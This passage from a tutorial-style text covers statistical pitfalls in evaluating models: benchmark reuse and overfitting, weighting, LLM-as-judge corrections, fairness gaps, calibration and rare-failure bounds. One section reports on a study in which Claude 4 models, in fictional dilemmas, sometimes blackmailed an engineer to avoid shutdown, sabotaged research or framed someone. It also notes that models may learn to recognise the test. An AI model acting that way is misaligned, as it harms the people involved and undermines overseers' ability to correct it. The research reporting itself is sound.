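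In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests of the same model with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

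Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds random error with the same standard deviation. The winner will appear to be about 28 points better than the average variant, but about half of that lead will be luck. LMArena's 11 points look plausible for 3,000 votes, but the identical copies had margins of about ±21 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high.

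LMArena also argues that new votes soon remove the effect of luck, but this is only partly true if the old votes still count. After 2,000 new votes, an 11-point excess from the first 3,000 would still be 6.6 points. If the company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Leaving out the votes the company used to choose the model would be simpler. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and allowing, for example, no more than three variants at a time.

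Collecting new votes also can't correct for developers tuning a model to please Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. But there was a similar case on the live site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

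### What fresh test sets show

If reusing a test set causes serious overfitting, it should show up on ImageNet, since researchers had tuned models on the same 50,000 pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the pictures from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

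Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = overfitting by reuse + difference between the two sets of pictures + sampling error.

Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 pictures. To separate the other two parts, they compared old and new models. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same pictures. If they owed their progress to overfitting, they should have lost more on the new test, but they lost slightly less. The scores closely followed the line

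new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and again the better models lost less. This is good evidence that most of the progress was real, though it can't rule out a small amount of overfitting that all the models share.

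*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. A separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking in each competition.

### Bias in the new ImageNet test

The new pictures were harder, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues chose them.

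A picture's selection frequency is the share of annotators who agree that it matches its label. Pictures with a high selection frequency are easier for models too, so Recht and colleagues tried to match the old and new sets on this measure. They showed each candidate picture to about ten annotators, then chose candidates so that the new set's measured frequencies matched those of the original pictures.

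Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, so the original ten flips cannot reveal the difference. If the person flips them all ten more times, the rigged coins land heads ten times again and the fair ones about five times.

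The candidate pictures were like the fair coins, because most had not been screened as ImageNet's pictures had. A candidate accepted by seven or eight of ten annotators was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to be a poorer picture accepted by chance. In one simplified version of Engstrom and colleagues' model, ten annotators per picture produce a set in which 71% of the pictures have the intended quality and 29% are no better than unscreened candidates. With 40 annotators, the 29% falls to 9%.

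Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, showing each picture to 40 new annotators. The new set's average had originally been slightly higher than ImageNet's, at 73% against 71%, but this time it was lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They also repeated the original matching with five annotators per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

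They estimated that the difference in selection frequency explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from overfitting by reuse, other differences between the sets, or both. This estimate depends on the statistical method, and two simpler methods left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. With any of the three methods, overfitting by reuse probably accounts for only a few points after a decade of tuning.

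### Why reuse often does little harm, and when it might

Similarity between models is one reason for this. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who care only about clearly beating the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a third explanation, based on how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who has never seen the test results. If 20 yes-or-no choices are enough, there are only about a million possible models. On ImageNet's 50,000 pictures, the worst-case limit for a million models is 1.3 points.

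These explanations may not cover how developers test language models, which often get separate scores for many abilities and risks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until counting only clear improvements no longer protects against overfitting. Its controlled attacks exploited four language-model benchmarks, but the paper does not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

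AI agents that do machine-learning research also check their validation data, the data they use to choose between models, far more often than people could. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on Kaggle-style competitions in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had evidently produced better entries than the ones they chose, but part of the gain must be luck, because the experiments used the same test scores to pick the entries and to grade them.

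*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a defence called REUSE for agents that repeatedly modify themselves. The agent learns only whether the test accepted or rejected each change, and the method divides the permitted risk of error among all the possible sequences of answers. Over ten decisions, an agent could face any of 1,023 different tests, depending on the earlier answers, so dividing a 5% risk equally would allow each test about 0.005%. An improvement would then have to be about 3.9 standard errors to be accepted, compared with 1.6 for a single test, so many small but real gains would be rejected.

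### Tuning to a safety test

Developers can also overfit to a type of test case rather than to particular cases. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations, and a safety test covers only one type, which makes up a tenth of them. If developers train the assistant on that type until it misbehaves in only 1% of those situations, its rate on the test falls to 1%, but its overall rate falls only to 18.1%.

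*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers used three such tests to measure whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

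Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The model may also learn to recognise the test.

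They had more success training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look quite different from the test, where the assistant itself faces the dilemma and can act. Yet training on them achieved the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model scored best overall on an older version of the separate audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal. Misbehaviour on the test was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude more closely.

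Training on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was based on the test's dilemmas.

The audit results are better evidence than the test results. The researchers compared many variants of the training data on the test, which turned it into validation data, so the winning variant's score probably includes some luck. Luck can't explain a fall from 22% to about 1%, but it could easily explain a difference between 1% and 2%. However, the audits cover a limited range of situations, and Anthropic carried them out on its own models.

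Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a failure can still make sense for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. In that case, the developers want to fix exactly what the test measures. Blackmail in a fictional office matters mainly as a sign of how the model would behave elsewhere, and developers can no longer use it to predict that behavior once they have trained on it.

### How many looks to allow

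The carmaker's developers will want to test many versions of their pedestrian detector. They can use a validation set as often as they like, provided nobody reports its scores as the detector's performance. They need to decide in advance how many times they can run the final test.

With 1,000 encounters and a pass mark of eight misses, a detector exactly at the 1.5% limit has a 3.6% chance of passing. If the carmaker tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or 52%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the tester has to divide it among the looks and lower the pass mark:

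| Looks allowed | Most misses allowed at each look | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% miss rate passes a given look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 4 | 44% |

These pass marks remain valid even if the developers build each version in response to the last result, as long as they learn only that the last version failed and testing stops at the first pass. Every reply before that pass is the same, so the developers can't use the replies to fit the test. If the tester tells them the number of misses or shows them the pedestrians the detector missed, the table no longer applies and the next version needs new encounters. Every test of a version counts, even if the carmaker later abandons that version.

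A limit of one or two test-set evaluations per release is sensible for most products. If developers expect to need ten, they probably haven't done enough work on the validation set.

### What to hold back and when to retire a test

It is best to collect more test cases than necessary at the start and keep a random portion in reserve. Recht and colleagues would have preferred to use such a reserve, but knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A random reserve comes from the same population as the original test set, so testers don't have to match new cases to old ones, which would risk the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found.

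For a safety test, developers should hold back whole types of situation as well as individual cases. If they train on dilemmas about blackmail and sabotage, the final test could include dilemmas about fraud or a cover-up, written by people who haven't seen the training data. Developers should also reserve at least one audit that they never use to choose training methods.

A test is no longer useful as a final check once the developers have used up the permitted looks, studied its individual failures or trained on cases made to resemble it. The tester should then open part of the reserve and report the new score. The tester doesn't first need to prove that the old score was too high, which would often be impossible. Picking the best of 20 equal and independent models produces an excess of 1.87 standard errors, while the difference between scores on two equally large tests has a standard error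 1.41 times that of one score. The excess could therefore easily be mistaken for chance variation, however large the tests are. The developers can add the old cases to the validation set and look at them as often as they like.

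## Estimating accuracy and fairness without statistical bias

A fresh, secret test that developers use only once can still give a biased result. Suppose the carmaker tests its pedestrian detector on 4,000 new encounters, 3,800 by day and 200 at night. The detector misses 38 people by day (1%) and 12 at night (6%). Its overall miss rate is 1.25% (50 of 4,000), with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests, as long as sampling error is the only error. This test has another error, because 5% of its encounters happen at night, compared with 20% on the road.

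### Weighting the cases

To correct the mix, the tester combines the two miss rates in their true proportions:

(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 2.0%.

The same correction can be applied to individual cases by weighting each one by its group's share of the operating population divided by that group's share of the test. A day case then counts as 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 of a case and a night case as 0.20/0.05 = 4 cases. The 38 day misses count as 32 and the 12 night misses as 48, for a total of 80 misses in 4,000 cases.

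The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(0.8² × 0.01 × 0.99/3,800 + 0.2² × 0.06 × 0.94/200) = 0.36 percentage points,

so the interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.7%. The bias from the wrong mix is gone, but the result can neither confirm nor refute the overall limit of 1.5%. The interval is wide because 87% of the variance comes from the 200 night cases. The carmaker also set a separate limit of 1.5% for the night, and there the result is clear. A detector exactly at that limit would miss three of the 200 on average, and 12 or more in fewer than one test in 1,000.

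Weighting requires the right shares. If 25% of encounters happen at night, rather than 20%, the estimate should be 2.25%. The night cases in the test must also resemble night encounters on the road. Suppose the tester filmed all 200 night cases on lit streets, but half of night encounters happen on unlit roads, where the detector misses 12%. The true miss rate at night is then 9%, and the overall rate is 2.6% if 20% of encounters happen at night. Weighting cannot correct this error, because the test contains no unlit roads.

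### Deciding how many cases to collect

It is better to fix the mix before collecting the data. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the operating population into groups and decides in advance how many cases to draw from each. For a fixed total, the most precise choice is Neyman allocation, which makes the number from each group proportional to

(the group's share of the population) × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate)).

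If the miss rates are 1% and 6%, the carmaker could have split its 4,000 encounters like this:

| Plan | Day | Night | Margin of error on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 3,800 | 200 | ±0.71 points |
| In proportion to the road | 3,200 | 800 | ±0.43 points |
| Neyman allocation | 2,505 | 1,495 | ±0.39 points |

If the miss rates were the same, either of the last two plans would put the whole interval above 1.5%, and the carmaker would know that the detector fails overall. Neyman allocation requires a guess at the miss rates, perhaps from a small pilot test. A bad guess makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

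Nessler and colleagues insist on random sampling from a defined population, but they accept drawing critical cases more often if the tester adapts the performance measure to match. They want a precise mathematical argument for each such test, which the weights above provide.

### Active testing

Sometimes inputs are plentiful but getting the right answers for them is expensive. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 new scans but can pay specialists to check only 400. In active testing, the tester uses a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run, to find the scans most worth checking.

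Say the surrogate marks 1,000 scans as difficult. The tumour model is wrong on 20% of those and on 1% of the other 9,000, which makes 290 errors, or 2.9%. The hospital picks 200 scans at random from each group, and the specialists find 40 errors among the difficult scans and two among the easy ones. The raw error rate is 42/400 = 10.5%, which is far too high. But each difficult scan stands for five scans and each easy one for 45, so the corrected estimate is

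(40 × 5 + 2 × 45) / 10,000 = 2.9%.

Its standard error is 0.69 points, compared with 0.84 for 400 scans picked at random from the whole collection. A random sample would need about 585 scans to be as precise. The drawback is that each error among the easy scans adds 0.45 points to the estimate, so the result is unstable if the surrogate wrongly classifies many scans as easy.

In *Active Testing* (2021), the tester chooses cases one at a time, and each new label helps to decide which case to check next. This made the method computationally intensive for large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using a surrogate model that learns from examples in its prompt, needs no updating as labels arrive and can be smaller than the model under test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate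 Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to generated answers with a method that needs no training and is unbiased in theory.

The correction works only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A hospital that checks only the 400 most suspicious scans can't calculate an overall error rate from them. The corrected figure also applies only to the 10,000 scans in the collection, not to scans from other hospitals.

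### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test finds. Calculating it requires finding the cases the test missed, and a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much work that takes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the AI group.

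Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). If the researchers had stopped there, every cancer they knew of would have been one that screening had found, and both methods would have appeared to have a sensitivity of 100%. Instead, they followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, so sensitivity was

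338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without.

These percentages depend on the follow-up period. Some interval cancers grew after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. According to estimates that ecancer cites, only 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. If that holds for this trial, sensitivity to visible cancers was about 93–95% with AI and 90–93% without.

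On the other hand, when screening misses a slow cancer and nobody diagnoses it within two years, the screening result counts as a correct negative. The trial's totals suggest many such cases. Random assignment should give two groups of nearly equal size about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Part of the difference may be chance. If all of it reflects undetected cancers in the standard group, that group's sensitivity was 262/420, or 62%. Some of those cancers might never have harmed anyone, so finding them isn't necessarily a benefit.

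ecancer also describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The interval around that figure runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it could easily be chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it achieved that.

A hospital that can't follow every patient can follow a random sample. Suppose its model flags 500 of 10,000 patients, and further tests confirm tumours in 400 of them. The hospital then thoroughly examines 950 of the other 9,500 patients, chosen at random, and finds ten tumours. Since it examined one in ten of these patients, the model missed about 100 tumours in total, and its sensitivity is about 400/500 = 80%, with an interval of roughly 68% to 89%. This assumes that the examination finds every tumour. If doctors instead examine the patients who look most ill, they will find more tumours per examination,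 and multiplying by ten will underestimate the model's sensitivity.

A lender has a harder version of this problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and give each one a high weight. Some of these loans will go bad, but the loans in this random share are the only direct evidence of how many good customers the model rejects.

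### Judges that make mistakes

Even a perfect sample gives a biased result if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of conversations, and a language model acts as judge. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of the failures. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it passes 95% of the acceptable conversations. Of 10,000 conversations, 200 are failures and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. The total is 670, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. In general, if p is the true failure rate,

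observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The false alarms also hide progress. If developers halve the true rate to 1%, the observed rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.85%.

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

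When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity estimated from the calibration set is 0.95, the corrected rate is 2%, but an estimate of 0.94 gives 0.8% and an estimate of 0.96 gives 3.1%.

A judge's errors can also make a system look unfair when it isn't. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time for each of two groups of users, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for one group and 0.90 for the other, perhaps because it marks an unfamiliar dialect as an error. The observed failure rates are then 6.7% and 11.6%. Applying the same correction to both groups would leave a false gap, so the tester has to calibrate the judge separately for each group.

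All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, so they recover what the human labellers would have said, including their mistakes. If the labellers overlook the same failures as the judge, the corrected rate will leave those failures out.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. The tester measures how far the judge's average differs from the human average on a small sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's average on a large one:

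estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate on the small sample).

Suppose people label 1,000 of the assistant's conversations, chosen at random, and the judge alone labels another 10,000. In the small sample, people find 20 failures and the judge flags 67, so the judge is 4.7 points too high. It flags 6.7% of the large sample, and the estimate is 6.7 − 4.7 = 2.0%. The 95% margin of error is

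1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/1,000 + variance of judge/10,000).

The closer the judge is to the human labels, the smaller the margin. In this example it is 1.45 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its 10,000 extra labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample).

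With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The method calculates the best value from the data, which here is about 0.24. These are the results of each approach if all the counts come out as expected:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.7% | ±0.49 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | ±0.87 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 2.0% | ±1.70 points |
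| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.45 points |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | ±0.77 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is far from the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the widest because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes and leaves out the 20 failures that people found directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the formula.

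The formula is safer when the calibration set has a different mix of failures and acceptable conversations from the test set. Suppose the tester deliberately fills the calibration set with equal numbers of each. People label 50% of the conversations as failures, and the judge flags 47.5%. Prediction-powered inference would treat the judge's rate as 2.5 points too low and raise the estimate to 9.2%. The formula still gives 2.0%, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI++ is the better choice when the tester can draw the calibration set at random from the test cases, and the formula is better when the tester has to reuse an old calibration set.

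Most of this work also assumes that the choice of cases does not depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The paper offers a version for rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

### How good a judge has to be

The gain from a judge depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. When only 2% of conversations are failures, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a ρ² of 0.23, and PPI++ makes the 1,000 human labels worth about 1,260. If 30% of conversations were failures, the same judge would have a ρ² of 0.72 and the labels would be worth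 about 2,860. Judges therefore help least with rare failures, which are the ones that safety tests mostly look for.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen formula gives better estimates than human labels alone, assuming the judge can label unlimited outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% in the most favourable case, when half the outputs pass, and above about 98% when 2% fail. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

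On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, at about ±9 to ±13 points.

Judging which of two answers people prefer is especially hard. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of comparisons, but the correlation (ρ) was only 0.18, which gives a ρ² of 0.03, far below Arawjo's minimum.

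### Comparing two models with one judge

Testers often hope that a judge's bias will cancel out when they compare two models, but it doesn't cancel if the judge treats the models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

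| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and gave the wrong model a confident lead. The formula divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a number that small magnifies every mismatch. Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead, though it correctly put Gemma ahead.

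Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. These checks can miss problems. On mathematics questions, J was moderate and didn't clearly differ between the models, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were nearly equal. If a comparison matters, it is worth paying people to label answers from both models.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that high agreement with people is a poor defence of raw judge scores, although researchers often rely on it. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for longer answers produces a statistically significant difference.

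### Testing a limit with an imperfect judge

A safety test usually has to show that a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the rate that the judge would report. If the limit is 3% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the converted limit is

(0.03 × 0.90) + (0.97 × 0.05) = 7.55%.

They then lower the pass mark to allow for sampling error in the test and in the estimates of the judge's error rates. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, the pass mark is about 6.3%. The assistant's true failure rate is 2%, but its failure rate according to the judge is 6.7%, so it doesn't pass. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be about 7.1% and the assistant would pass.

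The 1,000 human labels would have been enough without the judge. People found 20 failures, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 3%, exactly at the limit, would have 20 or fewer in only about 3% of tests. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which the judge helps, but they illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less. For a limit of a few per cent, the tester should do this calculation before paying for a judge.

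### Gaps between small groups

Fairness tests are statistically biased even with perfect sampling and labels. Suppose a model has the same 10% error rate for ten groups of people, and the tester has 100 cases from each. The standard error of each group's measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. By chance, some measured rates will be too high and others too low, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 9 points, although the true gap is zero. With 400 cases per group, the expected gap is still about 4.6 points.

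Smaller groups make this much worse. If a tester divides the same 1,000 people by age, sex and region into 50 groups of 20, the expected gap is about 27 points. A developer's model can therefore look less fair than a competitor's identical model because it was tested on fewer people.

One remedy is to compare the observed gap with what chance would produce. If ten groups of 100 all had the same error rate, the gap would exceed about 13 points in only one test in 20, so a gap of 9 points is no evidence of unfairness and a gap of 20 is strong evidence. When the groups differ in size, the tester can estimate the gap expected from chance by simulating many tests in which every group has the same error rate.

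To estimate how much the groups really differ, the tester can subtract the variance due to chance:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average of (error rate × (1 − error rate) / cases).

If the ten rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25. Chance accounts for about 9 of that, which leaves 16, or a true standard deviation of about 4 points. This estimate is rough with only ten groups, and if the remaining variance is negative, the tester should report zero.

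A tester can split the data in half, use one half to find the groups with the best and worst results, and measure the gap between those groups on the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the measurement is unbiased for those two groups. But it uses only half the cases, and the tester may have picked the wrong groups.

These corrections all assume that the cases within a group are a random sample of that group. They also make it easy to excuse a real problem. With 100 cases per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 8 points, so a developer could find "no significant difference" when one group really has 5 points more errors. A better test sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and requires the whole confidence interval to lie within it. To show that two groups with 10% error rates differ by less than 3 points, the tester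 needs at least 770 cases from each, and considerably more to have a good chance of success.

### Small samples and calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) has a similar bias. It ignores the sign of the difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

If a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 100 answers with 80% confidence, the share of correct answers in that bin will differ from 80% by 3.2 percentage points on average. With ten such bins, the measured expected calibration error (ECE) will be roughly 3%, even though the true ECE is zero. If the tester sorts the same 1,000 answers into 100 bins of ten, the measured ECE rises to about 10%. Using very few bins can make the estimate too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

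The tester can measure this bias by simulation. A program marks each answer right or wrong at random, using the model's stated confidence as the probability of "right". It then calculates the ECE and repeats the process 1,000 times. The average ECE is what a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get on this test. If that average is 3.1% and the real model gets 3.4%, the test shows no sign of poor calibration.

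A measure based on squared distances allows a more direct correction. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, an unbiased estimate of the squared distance for that bin is

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers in the bin. For a bin with 100 answers, 80% confidence and 84% accuracy, this is 0.0016 − 0.0014 = 0.0002. Nearly all of the apparent error is what chance would produce.

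### Intervals that are wide enough

After the tester has removed the bias, the interval must still cover all the sampling error. Many intervals are too narrow because the cases aren't independent. Suppose a test asks ten questions about each of 100 documents, and a language model gets 80% right. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the margin of error would be 2.5 points. But a model that misreads a document is likely to get several questions about it wrong. For m questions per document and a correlation r between answers about the same document, the variance grows by a factor of

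1 + (m − 1) × r.

If r is 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the true margin is 4.8 points. The 1,000 questions provide as much information as 270 independent ones. The tester can get the right interval by calculating one score for each document and working out the standard error from those 100 scores. The carmaker should do the same with journeys, since one foggy evening can produce a dozen misses.

A similar mistake is to count repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so testers run each task more than once. Suppose a model always passes 60 of 100 tasks and passes the other 40 half the time. Its average is 80%. The standard error is 4.0 points with one run and 2.8 with the average of five runs. Treating the five runs as 500 separate tasks would give 1.8, which is too small. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would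 not fall below 2.4 points, because the 100 tasks are a sample. Arawjo recommends showing how much the results vary on each task as well as the average, since an unstable model can have a good average.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals are also unreliable with fewer than about 100 cases. If a model passes 29 of 30 tasks, the standard interval is 96.7% ± 6.4 points, which extends to an impossible 103%. A popular alternative is bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws 30 results at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies. This gives an interval of 90% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for pass/fail results on small tests, is 83% to 99%. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting. For comparisons of two models on the same pass/fail tasks, no bootstrap method produced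 intervals that contained the true difference as often as they should, even with 100 tasks.

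## Estimating the rate of rare safety failures

Some of the failures that matter most are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. On the carmaker's assumptions, a car whose camera model just meets the 1.5% limit would fail to brake in an emergency about once in 6.7 million encounters with pedestrians. A random test of 4,000 encounters would almost certainly contain no such failure. Even if the car failed 100 times as often, the test would have a 94% chance of containing none.

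### The rule of three

A test with no failures does at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

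p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 random trials produce no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

To support a claim that its car fails at most once in 6.7 million encounters, the carmaker would need 20 million random encounters without a failure. A car exactly at that limit would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a car with a tenth of that failure rate would still not pass about one time in four.

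### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no worse. With R for the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C for the confidence, their formula is

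n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Here R is 1 − 0.0000000109 and C is 0.95, so n is 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

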